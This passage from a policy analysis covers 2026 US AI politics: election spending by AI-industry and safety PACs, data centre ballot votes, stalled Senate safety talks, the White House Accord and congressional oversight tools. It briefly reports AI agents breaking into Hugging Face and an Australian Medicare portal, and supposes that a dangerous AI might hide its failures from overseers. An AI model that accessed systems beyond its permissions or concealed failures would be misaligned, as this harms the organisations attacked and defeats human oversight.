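The exception was South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, used the support against her, calling her "Data Center Darline", and won. (Rouhandeh gives $4.5 million, from filings up to September, and White gives $4.1 million. The money covered Graham's primary runoff as well as the general election.)

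*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (Sataua and White, 2026) describes the seven races in the table. Some of the money went to primaries, and the vote shares are from the morning after the election.

| Race | Leading the Future's side | Public First's side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Republican, $4.8 million | None | Democrat won, 51.1% to 46.7% |
| Nebraska, Senate | None | Republican, $274,000 | Republican won, 50.3% to 43.7% |
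| Florida, 25th District | Democrat, $260,000 | Republican, $857,000 | Democrat won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Montana, 1st District | Republican, $590,000 | None | Democrat won, 51.5% to 45.7% |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Republican, $509,000 | None | Democrat won, 50.1% to 46.8% |
| Colorado, 8th District | None | Against the Republican, $600,000 | Democrat won |
| Alabama, 2nd District | None | Republican, $960,000 | Democrat won |

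Leading the Future's side won one of its four races, and Public First's side won two of its four. Predicting that the Republican would lose every race, without considering AI, would have been right in six of the seven. Florida was the only race in the table where the networks opposed each other, and the Democrat won it with less than a third as much AI money as his opponent.

In *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*, Friedman (2026) reports that Democrats flipped at least seven Senate seats and that NBC projected they would win at least 258 House seats, their most since 1993. With a swing that large, many of the Republicans who lost would have lost whatever their views on AI. The swing also makes AI's critics look more successful than they were, because they mostly targeted Republicans. Rouhandeh found that by late October, groups sceptical of AI had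 spent $9 million attacking Republicans and under $1 million attacking Democrats.

### Why win rates mislead

The networks' records looked strong before November. Of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed, 25 had won their primaries, one had lost and two had yet to face voters, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's office website. Public First Action had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost.

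A group can get a record like that by picking favourites. If it backed 26 candidates who each already had a 95% chance of winning, about 25 would be expected to win even if its money had no effect. White shows the same for crypto, where the figures are more detailed. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the likely or clear favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Its success rate was therefore 91% overall, but 56% in the races where its money had a real chance of mattering. Even the 56% doesn't measure the effect of the money, since some of those ten candidates might have won without it.

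Candidates can also lose seats considered safe for their party. Fox News described Montana's 1st District as reliably Republican when Leading the Future pledged money to Aaron Flint's primary campaign. Flint won the primary but lost the general election.

Election spending may still have bought influence in the safest districts. In March, Leading the Future spent at least $500,000 on each of three House candidates in Texas and North Carolina who won Republican primaries in heavily Republican seats (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season*). Comparing their votes on AI bills over the next few years with those of similar Republicans who got no such help would give better evidence of influence than counting wins. The comparison would have to account for the fact that Leading the Future presumably chose candidates who already agreed with it.

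### Data centres on the ballot

Local ballot measures about data centres let voters express a view on the AI industry more directly. Voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 measures, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. Stanciuc counts measures in ten states, while Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, counts them in thirteen.

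Ohio held 21 of the votes. Ten of its cities and villages changed their charters to restrict very large data centres, and several of the changes passed with more than 70% of the vote. Conserve Ohio, a local campaign with members from both parties, supported the changes. In Piqua, a city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, residents removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it. Build American AI, an affiliate of Leading the Future, had spent heavily in Ohio, but every measure there went against the industry.

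These votes are much better evidence of salience than a poll, since people turned out and changed local law, and in Piqua some officials lost their jobs. But the voters were mostly deciding about their own surroundings. Their concerns included energy bills and land use (Betz, 2026, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*) and pollution (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). Many Texans resented the state's tax exemption for data centres, which one research group expects to cost $3.3 billion. An organiser in El Paso told Ruddock that rural voters had noticed officials closing schools for lack of money while giving billions to data centres.

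Votes on data centres don't show what voters think about testing models for dangerous abilities. Someone worried about extinction and someone worried about the water supply could vote the same way. A town that bans a data centre also doesn't make the models safer, because the company can build elsewhere. Gina Hinojosa, who won the Texas governorship, campaigned for a moratorium on data centre construction until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Once those laws pass, developers could resume building without meeting any standard for the AI itself.

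The result also overstates how united the country is. Local measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised, so 40 out of 41 doesn't represent American towns as a whole. In an NBC exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their own community, and about a quarter did not.

The votes could still affect AI development by making computing power scarcer. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned American capacity. Mathis (2026), in *Is AI on defense after the midterms?*, reports Politico's view that the restrictions are unlikely to stop construction but could make it more expensive. Developers could also move to states with fewer restrictions.

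The indirect effect on politicians may matter more for safety rules. Greg Casar, who proposed the ban on superintelligence with Bernie Sanders, called the revolt over data centres an "early tremor" of something larger. Josh Hawley, co-sponsor of one of the Senate's AI bills, endorsed a national moratorium on data centres a week after the election. Politicians who see that voters like them to fight AI companies may be more willing to vote for audits. They may equally restrict some data centre construction, tell voters they have dealt with AI, and leave the models unregulated.

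### Whether AI won the election for Democrats

Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped Democrats win. Some evidence supports this. In the exit poll, 56% of respondents called the issue a crucial or major factor, and Democrats who had campaigned against the data centre boom won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. In Georgia, where power bills were the main complaint, Democrats also took control of the commission that regulates utilities, for the first time since 1996.

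Adam Kovacevich, who leads a trade group founded with backing from Google, Amazon, Meta and Apple, sees an anti-Trump wave in the midterm results and little evidence of a mandate to crack down on AI. He points out that Democratic candidates for governor who opposed bans on data centres won more often than those who supported them (Landymore, 2026, *Tech Industry in Denial That the Midterms Show Everyone Hates Them*). But if the opponents of bans mostly ran in safely Democratic states, they would have won more often even if their position lost them votes.

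A fairer test would compare each candidate's result with the party's usual result in that state. Researchers could also compare Democrats who ran ads against technology companies or data centres with Democrats in similar places who didn't. Democrats ran such ads in more than 130 federal and state races, according to a Semafor analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). If the Democrats who ran them gained more, that would be decent evidence that the issue changed votes. For now, it seems likely that data centres helped Democrats in some places, but voters were also angry about prices and Trump, and the swing reached well beyond the states where data centres dominated the campaign.

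### Whether industry money writes the rules

Anthropic's support for Public First raises a different objection, that companies funding pro-regulation groups may shape the rules to suit themselves. Earle reports that some members of Congress suspect Anthropic of using safety to shut out competitors. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat, told him that a company gains from regulation "because it hinders your competitors".

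Safety rules can favor large AI companies without anyone lying about safety, because compliance has fixed costs. If every AI developer had to pay $10 million a year for audits, the cost would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales and 20% for one with $50 million. The large company might welcome the rule even though it has to pay. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, goes further and argues that big business has no need to capture the regulations because it created them.

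Anthropic says it wants "flexible regulation" that lets people enjoy the benefits of AI, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Its defenders can argue that a careful company has an honest reason to want rules that also bind its careless rivals. Lawmakers can protect small firms by exempting them, as the FRONTIER Act would. And it would be strange for OpenAI's president to pay for a campaign against strict rules if they simply helped the biggest developers.

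That last argument doesn't exonerate either side. Leading the Future's donors also want a particular rule, a national one that would override stricter state laws. Campaign Legal Center criticises the donors behind both networks for using their wealth to choose the people who will regulate them. The more serious danger with Public First may be that its money limits how strict a rule legislators will support. A legislator who owes a seat to the group would find it easier to vote for audits that Anthropic supports than for a pause or liability that Anthropic might oppose.

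Anthropic's motives don't determine whether a proposed rule is good, but they are a reason to read its details closely. Important details include which companies the rule exempts, who pays and approves the auditors, and whether a regulator can tighten the rule later without the industry's consent. A rule that exempts small developers and lets the government stop models made by the company backing it would be a poor way to shut out competitors.

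## How accidents and insiders' warnings open the way to legislation

Phone calls, marches and election money apply steady pressure, but legislatures tend to respond in bursts. A bill can sit in committee for years and then pass within months because a plane has crashed or a tanker has run aground. Political scientists call such an accident a focusing event, meaning a sudden, visible disaster that draws public and political attention to a problem. AI had several in 2026, and then people inside the leading companies began to warn the public. By early December the United States had many bills and a voluntary agreement signed at the White House, but no federal law.

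### Why an accident is not enough

In the late 1970s the American political scientist John Kingdon conducted 247 interviews with people who worked on federal health and transport policy, to find out why some ideas suddenly get serious attention. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) he concluded that three things have to coincide. People in government must see a problem they ought to solve. Somebody must already have a proposal that specialists consider workable and legislators consider affordable. The politics must also be favourable, perhaps because of an election or a change in the public mood.

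Problems, policy proposals and politics each develop largely on their own schedule. Specialists often work out a proposal years before anyone wants it, then wait for a problem to attach it to. Kingdon calls the moment when all three can come together a policy window, and he found that windows close quickly. The accident drops out of the news, or the sympathetic official leaves. A window can also close because people feel they have dealt with the problem, even if they did very little.

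Kingdon's theory explains laws better than it predicts them. If a bill passes, one can always say the policy window was open, and if it fails, that the politics weren't right. Campaigners can still use the theory, because the proposal is the part they control. They can draft a bill and find two sponsors before an accident happens.

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland compared how Congress and the press reacted to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that a lot depended on who was organised to make use of the event. After earthquakes, Congress discussed engineers' and geologists' ideas for preventing damage. No comparable group was organised around hurricanes, and discussion after them was mostly about relief. Congress had been arguing about liability for oil spills for some 14 years when the Exxon Valdez spilled its oil off Alaska in March 1989. It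 passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, critics saw proof that reactors were dangerous, while the industry saw proof that the containment building worked. AI is closer to the nuclear case, since both sides are organised and each can interpret the same incident in its own way.

In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland counts a new law after a disaster as learning only if people debated why the disaster happened and the law reflects that debate. Otherwise, a government may adopt something that only resembles a response, which he calls superstitious learning.

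Accidents can prompt government action even when nobody is hurt. In the summer of 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention disclosed that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a government storeroom near Washington. Nobody fell ill, but scientists had been arguing since 2011 about experiments that make flu viruses spread more easily, so critics had a proposal ready. In October the White House paused new federal funding for such work on flu, SARS and MERS. It didn't need Congress to do this because it controlled the grants. It lifted the pause three years later. The accidents involved poor handling of ordinary samples, so the pause addressed a related danger rather than the one they had revealed.

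### The families of Flight 3407

Colgan Air Flight 3407 crashed into a house near Buffalo, New York, on 12 February 2009, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. Colgan was a regional airline that flew under Continental's brand. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the captain had responded to a stall warning by pulling the nose up, when he needed to push it down. He had failed several flight tests earlier in his career, and Colgan didn't know about all of them. Both pilots were probably tired. The first officer had travelled overnight from Seattle to get to work.

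Relatives of the dead organised, travelled to Washington repeatedly, attended hearings and met legislators. They could draw on existing proposals, because the safety board had been asking for better rules on pilot fatigue since 1990 and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had proposed some in 1995 but never finished them. It also helped that New York's senators, including Chuck Schumer, took up the cause, and that Congress had to pass some aviation law because the FAA's legal authority kept expiring.

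The House passed a safety bill by 409 votes to 11 in October 2009. It stalled in the Senate for nine months, until its sponsors put the main provisions into a short extension of the FAA's authority. President Obama signed the extension on 1 August 2010, almost 18 months after the crash. The law required the FAA to write rules on fatigue, training and a database of pilots' records. The FAA finished the fatigue rule in 2011, but didn't finish the database rule until 2021, twelve years after the crash. The database rule might have taken even longer if victims' relatives hadn't kept pressing for it.

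The most disputed part of the law is its experience requirement. Before the law, a first officer could join an airline with about 250 hours of flying. Since August 2013 most have needed 1,500, though military pilots and graduates with aviation degrees can qualify with fewer. The families have continued to defend the requirement. When regional airlines' allies in Congress tried to loosen it in 2023, the families returned to Washington, and the 2024 aviation law left it in place.

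Supporters of the hours rule point out that for almost 16 years after Flight 3407, no crash of a US passenger airliner killed more than one person, whereas regional airlines had at least four deadly crashes in the six years up to and including Colgan's. The run ended in January 2025, when an army helicopter and a regional jet collided over Washington, and nobody blames that collision on the airline pilots' hours. But four and a half of the safe years came before the rule took effect. Airlines were also changing their training, rest schedules and use of safety data, so the rule can't account for all of the improvement and may not account for much of it.

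Critics add that both Colgan pilots had well over 1,500 hours when they crashed, and that the safety board never recommended that minimum. Supporters reply that the captain had only about 600 hours when Colgan hired him, so the rule would have barred him then. That's fair, but he could have built up the missing hours in small planes in good weather without learning how to recover an airliner from a stall. The 2015 Pilot Source Study, by university researchers, found that new hires under the rule needed more extra training than earlier ones had. Those universities train pilots and benefit from the lower hour requirement for graduates, and needing extra training doesn't necessarily make a pilot more likely to crash. Still, the evidence for the rule is thin, given that it made most pilots wait at least a year longer to join an airline.

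The hours rule was also the easiest part of the law to explain to a legislator, because anyone can understand a required number of hours. Better stall training addresses the cause of the crash more directly, but explaining it takes an expert and a simulator.

### The incidents and resignations of 2026

Some AI proposals were ready well before the summer. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill in September 2025. It would create a Department of Energy programme to assess and monitor AI systems, and fine developers at least $1 million a day for deploying an advanced model without taking part. In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called a sharp change from the administration's earlier approach. In June, according to Roll Call's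 *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026), Democrats were already split between compromising with Republicans and holding out for sweeping rules. The later accidents therefore don't explain all of the year's activity.

Then AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, began breaking into other people's computers. One of the best-known cases came in July, when a test by OpenAI led to a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. IAPP reported that Hawley called OpenAI's conduct "reckless" and planned a Senate investigation. He and Blumenthal later wrote to congressional leaders that such attacks had "removed lingering doubts" about the harm agents could do.

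An OpenAI agent had also breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the government did not hear of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and that the government was planning tighter controls. A bill faces fewer obstacles in Australia's parliamentary system than in Congress, but planning is an early step.

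The delay matters for Birkland's theory of focusing events as well as for the Australians. In his theory, the public and officials learn of a focusing event at about the same time, as they do with a plane crash. A company that can withhold news of an incident for three months has some control over when the window for legislation opens, and it could wait until a legislature has adjourned. Compulsory incident reporting therefore informs regulators and also takes control over the timing of bad news away from companies.

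In the second week of September, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Rozen (2026) reports in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that Coxon said people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also spoke out. Within days, news broke that three senior senators, Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, were negotiating a safety bill. According to IAPP, people with knowledge of the talks told Semafor that Coxon's resignation was a large part of the reason.

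Surprisingly, Coxon's resignation moved senators more than a cyberattack had in two months. A plausible reason is that the attacks showed something had gone wrong but not how much it mattered, and Coxon, who had seen the work, offered an interpretation. The attacks probably also made him easier to believe, since researchers who resigned with similar warnings in earlier years had not prompted any majority leader to start drafting a bill.

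Not everyone took the warnings at face value. Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggested that the government could use existing laws, and that Anthropic and OpenAI were spending money so fast that finances might be the real reason for a slowdown. It is reasonable to suspect executives of that motive, but it is a poor explanation for why a researcher quit his job.

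### Three weeks in the Senate

The talks had unusual advantages. Thune, as majority leader, could schedule a vote himself, and Cruz chaired the committee that oversees the Commerce Department. OpenAI was publicly asking for mandatory national requirements, and its policy chief, Chris Lehane, also backed global standards that might slow the advance of AI.

The draft would also have let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test its products. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) first reported that negotiators were discussing a role for federal courts if the government wanted to block an unsafe model, so that the company could challenge the decision. Much of the bill's force would have depended on the meaning of "reasonable", which nobody had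 yet settled, according to Rozen's later article.

The negotiations soon ran into trouble. By 11 September the negotiators disagreed over how far to go. On 14 September, Trump said that existing powers were adequate, which suggested he wouldn't sign new rules. Solender reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson had already signalled that the House would not act before a six-week recess that ran past Election Day. On 16 September, the day the coalition of 20 organisations sent senators its letter, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window before the elections as "essentially shut". *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the morning of 29 September and that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the elections.

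In Kingdon's terms, Congress had a recognized problem and several proposals, but not the political conditions to pass them. It had little time left, and any bill it passed would go to a president who called the danger a hoax. The table shows how far each of the main federal proposals had got by early December.

| Proposal | What it would do | Furthest stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Federal evaluation of advanced models | Introduced in September 2025; sponsors pressed for a vote a year later |
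| FRONTIER Act (Trahan and Obernolte) | Transparency and independent assessment | Introduced in July 2026 and sent to committee; Trahan is rewriting it |
| Lieu and Moran's House bill | An off switch that a human can activate | No vote |
| Kennedy's Senate bill | Also a "kill switch" | Planned for introduction on 16 September; no vote |
| Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune's draft | Duty of care, government audits, limits on state laws | Talks stalled before they introduced a bill |
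| Sanders and Casar's bill | A ban on superintelligence and a pause | Unveiled on 23 September; no vote |
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer) | Federal requirements, outside checks and penalties | Outline published in November |

Congress had enacted none of these, and neither chamber had held a floor vote on one. In mid-September, senators themselves said that the bills then on offer weren't moving (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Any bill still pending when that Congress ends on 3 January 2027 expires, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it in the next one.

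Democrats take over both chambers in January and argue that the speed of AI development demands action, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the 56 Democratic senators would need four Republicans to join them, possibly including Hawley. The election may have restored the chance to legislate that was lost in September, this time because the politics changed and not because of a new accident. Trump can still veto any bill that passes.

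### The White House Accord

On the afternoon the Senate talks were reported to have failed, Trump met with the heads of the AI industry. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The one-page Accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The Accord isn't legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding".

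The Accord had no deadlines at first. The administration's AI task force adopted a charter in mid-October, Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, and agreed on deadlines with the companies in early December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, so a company could meet every deadline before an auditor has examined any of its models.

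Did the Accord relieve the pressure for a binding law, or prepare the way for one?

The Accord may have relieved pressure for legislation, since Kingdon argues that policy windows close once people feel a problem has been handled. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president presented the Accord as a choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. A senator who doesn't want to vote on AI can now point to the Accord's auditors and boards, and Trump can cite the Accord when he vetoes a bill.

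The Accord probably didn't cause the Senate bill to fail, because the talks had stalled before anyone signed the Accord. The White House had shared the outline of a voluntary security framework with companies in August, and the expectation of a deal may have made a law seem less urgent. But the recess, the disagreements and Trump's hostility are enough to explain the failure. Members of Congress also kept pursuing AI rules after the Accord. In November and December, House members published the SAFE AI Act outline, Van Hollen offered his plan for enforceable guardrails, and Trahan began making her own bill stricter.

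The Accord also leaves room for a law. It refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", and the White House was considering whether to give the agreement legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start". Once six companies have hired auditors and written internal standards, a legislator who wants to require audits can answer the complaint that nobody knows how to do them. Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert, advised AI leaders in Newsweek to expect action from Congress and build their internal controls now, which is roughly what they are already doing under the Accord.

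In a precedent from 2023, the Biden administration secured voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies in July and eight more in September, while saying that it was also moving urgently on regulation, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In October it issued a binding executive order, which Trump later revoked. The companies' commitments may have made the order easier to adopt. Unlike the Biden administration, which wanted rules, the current administration says it would rather not have them.

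So far, the Accord seems to have had little effect on the pressure for a law, much less than the November elections had. Its influence will depend on what the companies do in the next few months. If they miss the deadlines or hire auditors who publish nothing, supporters of regulation will have a fresh example of a broken or empty promise. If the audits are serious, opponents will have a better reason to wait than they had in September. The second outcome isn't obviously worse for people who want safer AI, but the audits would still bind only the companies that signed, which don't include Microsoft, although it agreed in May to government testing.

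### When accidents teach the wrong lesson, or come too late

Public attention fades. Soon after Katrina, New Orleans residents stopped naming flood protection as a top concern. The Colgan families were able to keep a bill alive for 18 months because they had lost relatives and stayed committed. The AI incidents of 2026 produced no comparable group. Hugging Face is a company with its own business to run, and the Medicare breach did little direct harm to any individual. Former employees such as Coxon are the nearest equivalent, but there are few of them, and a senator can turn them away more easily than he or she could a grieving parent.

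Minor accidents can reassure people. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), found that people who knew of a near miss tended to make riskier choices afterwards, because they took the good outcome as a sign of safety. After a dozen break-ins by AI agents that did little lasting damage, a legislator might reasonably conclude that the danger is manageable. The legislator may be right, but no one can tell from those incidents whether the next one will be much worse.

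Laws written after an accident also tend to fit that accident. The events of 2026 were mostly cyberattacks by agents, and the kill switch bills are a natural response. A switch could stop an agent that is out of control on its developer's computers. It wouldn't help if a copy were running somewhere else, or if a model had already explained to someone how to make a pathogen more contagious. A law requiring developers to look for severe risks in general would cover more, but it is harder to win support for one while attention is on hacking.

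The most serious problem is that some disasters may give no warning that people survive to act on. How much this matters depends on how often smaller accidents happen and how often they lead to a law. As an invented example, suppose serious warnings arrive at random about once every two years and catastrophes about once every 50. A warning then comes first 96% of the time (0.5 ÷ 0.52). But if one warning in ten leads to an effective law, the law comes before the catastrophe 71% of the time (0.05 ÷ 0.07). If warnings come once a decade and still one in ten leads to a law, that falls to 33% (0.01 ÷ 0.03).

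These calculations assume that warnings and catastrophes are independent, which may not be true. An AI system capable of causing a catastrophe might also be able to hide its failures until then, making warnings rarer when they are most needed. An engineered pandemic could likewise be the first sign that anyone had tried to make one. A government that acts only after accidents will handle such dangers badly, even if it learns well from the accidents that do happen.

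## What elected representatives can do without passing a law

Congress did not pass a frontier AI law in 2026, but its members have other powers, most of which don't need the president's signature. They can question officials and executives in public, ask for audits, form committees and commissions, and add clauses to bills that are going to pass anyway. The majority party can use these powers most because its members chair the committees and decide what to investigate. Democrats take over the chairs in both chambers in January 2027. They will be able to demand documents from AI companies even if Trump vetoes every AI bill.

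### Hearings and letters

A committee can issue a subpoena, a legally enforceable order to testify or hand over documents, although chairs usually invite witnesses first. Testimony goes on the public record, and knowingly lying to Congress is a crime. But members usually get only five minutes each, so few can pursue an evasive answer, and a hearing by itself produces no binding decision. At a December 2025 House subcommittee hearing on AI and biosecurity, the chairman, John Joyce, said the government must keep assessing whether its safeguards were adequate, and another member asked how AI could be used for good (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology*, 2025).

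Some of the best evidence that hearings have consequences comes from investigations of presidents. In *Investigating the President* (2016), Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler estimated that 20 extra days of investigative hearings in a month cut a president's approval by about 2.5 percentage points. Those hearings concerned alleged misconduct, so the result may not apply to hearings about harm that hasn't happened yet.

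Hearings lose much of their value when the public can't watch. In 2023 Schumer held nine closed "AI Insight Forums", at which technology executives briefed senators. Hickok and Rotenberg complain that the Senate released no comprehensive record of them, and that the resulting report emphasised new funding and contained little about guardrails. Schumer blamed the lack of a law on Republicans who walked away from negotiations, and public hearings might not have kept them negotiating. A transcript would at least have let voters compare what the executives told senators with what their companies did later.

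Any individual legislator can write to a company or an agency, but neither has to answer. In July 2024 five senators asked OpenAI whether it would keep its promise to devote 20% of its computing power to research on controlling superintelligent AI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, soon said that OpenAI would devote at least 20% to "safety efforts" across the whole company. That category was much vaguer, and the senators had no way to check his answer.

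Letters to other politicians are even weaker. On 16 September 2026, two Democrats led a bipartisan appeal for House leaders to act immediately on AI (Office of Representative Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). By early December, the House had not voted on any of the main frontier AI bills.

### Audits and required reports

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. It gives priority to audits that laws require, then to requests from committee leaders, including the minority party's senior member on each committee. It rarely has the staff to take requests from anyone else. By its own count, agencies carry out roughly 70% to 80% of its recommendations within four years, though many of these are small administrative fixes.

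GAO can also improve a safety standard. In January 2023 it reported that the health department reviewed experiments "reasonably anticipated" to create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen, but had never defined that phrase. The White House defined it in a new policy in May 2024. A panel of government science advisers had also asked for changes, so the new policy wasn't due to GAO alone. For AI, GAO could examine whether the Commerce Department has enough staff to test models, but GAO has no general right to inspect a private company's models.

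Congress can also instruct an agency to report by a certain date, often in the explanatory report that accompanies a spending bill. Such instructions usually aren't legally binding, but agencies tend to follow them because the same committee sets their next budget. Agencies still miss deadlines, usually without consequences.

Legislators then need someone who can judge the answers. Until 1995 they had the Office of Technology Assessment, whose specialists wrote studies for Congress alone. The new Republican majority stopped funding it that year. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) argues for bringing it back because legislators shouldn't have to rely on a technology's sellers to explain its risks. Giella reports that Van Hollen also wants to revive it. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so an appropriation would be enough to reopen it. The gap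 is smaller than it was because GAO has had its own science and technology team since 2019.

### Amendments to bills that must pass

Congress has passed a defence policy bill every year for more than six decades. A legislator whose own bill is stuck can try to attach it to the defence bill. Trump vetoed that year's defence bill in December 2020, for reasons unrelated to its AI provisions, and Congress overrode the veto, the only time it did so in his first term.

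Members propose hundreds of amendments to the annual defense bill. In the House, a committee controlled by the leadership decides which ones get a vote. A few senior members of the armed services committees then negotiate the final text, and they can drop provisions that one chamber has already passed. In 2025 the Senate's version would have made chipmakers offer advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China. The final bill left this out but required the Defense Department to set up a steering committee on the most advanced AI. A new committee is much easier to get through these negotiations than a rule that costs a company money. Opponents of regulation can also use the bill, and that year they tried unsuccessfully to add limits on state AI laws.

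### How commission advice becomes law

Congress often asks outside experts what to do when it can't decide. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) calls for a bipartisan commission on AI, made up of public officials and private experts. She points to the commissions that followed the Cold War and the attacks of 11 September 2001. The 9/11 Commission reported in July 2004, and a law reorganising the intelligence agencies followed in December. But the commission had the support of the families of nearly 3,000 victims, and the law still came more than three years after the attacks. Baird wants some steps, including placing independent reviewers inside AI companies, to begin without waiting for a commission.

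The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence shows how advice gets into law. Congress created it through the defence bill in 2018. Its 15 members, led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, sent Congress proposals while they were still working, some drafted as legislation that a committee could copy into its next bill. Eleven days after the final report came out in March 2021, two House subcommittees held a joint hearing on it, recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

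The commission backed a national research resource to give researchers outside the big companies access to computing power. The defence law that Congress passed over Trump's veto set up a task force to plan it. In January 2023 the task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation opened a small pilot a year later, but a bill to make the resource permanent lapsed at the end of 2024. One could count this recommendation as adopted, partly adopted or unfunded.

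The commission's biggest funding request, for federal spending on non-defence AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026, was less successful. Three years after that request, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* asked for the same $32 billion because Congress was still providing far less.

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense is a private body, funded largely by foundations, that Congress never asked for advice. Its first report, in October 2015, made 33 recommendations. One was a single national biodefense strategy, which Congress required in the defence law of December 2016. The Trump administration published the strategy in September 2018, about a year after the deadline. The commission had also wanted the vice president to take charge of biodefense, but the administration gave the job to the health secretary. In 2021, the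 commission reviewed progress and judged that the government had fully carried out only a handful of its specific proposals.

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology had an advantage over both, because four of its members sat in Congress and could introduce its proposals themselves. It made 49 recommendations in April 2025, and several became law that December in the annual defence bill. The best known was a version of the BIOSECURE Act, which restricts federal business with certain Chinese biotechnology companies. Legislators had introduced that bill more than a year before the commission reported, so the commission alone can't take credit for it.

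Nearly all tallies of adopted recommendations have problems like these, and the commissions usually do the counting themselves. A commission about to close has reason to show that it was worth the money, while one that hopes to continue, like the biodefense commission, has reason to stress how much remains undone. A tally also gives an easy change, such as a new task force, the same weight as $32 billion a year in funding. Following the two or three recommendations that would change the most is more informative.

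Commissions can also bring the industry into government. The AI commission's members included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. They knew the technology, but their companies stood to gain from the spending they recommended. The commission met in private until a privacy group sued and a federal judge ruled in 2020 that it had to open its meetings to the public.

### The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus

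A caucus is a group of legislators with a shared interest, and it can't issue subpoenas or send a bill to the floor. Representatives George Whitesides, Don Beyer and Nathaniel Moran launched one on AI safety on 19 November 2026 (Office of Representative George Whitesides, *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI*, 2026). The caucus plans to develop and endorse bills, help members' offices find experts, raise public awareness and give legislators outside the relevant committees a say. After a serious incident, it would bring in developers, experts and officials to brief members. These briefings may be the most useful part of its work, since the chance to change policy passes quickly and most legislators won't know what an incident means. However, developers can refuse to attend, or attend and say little.

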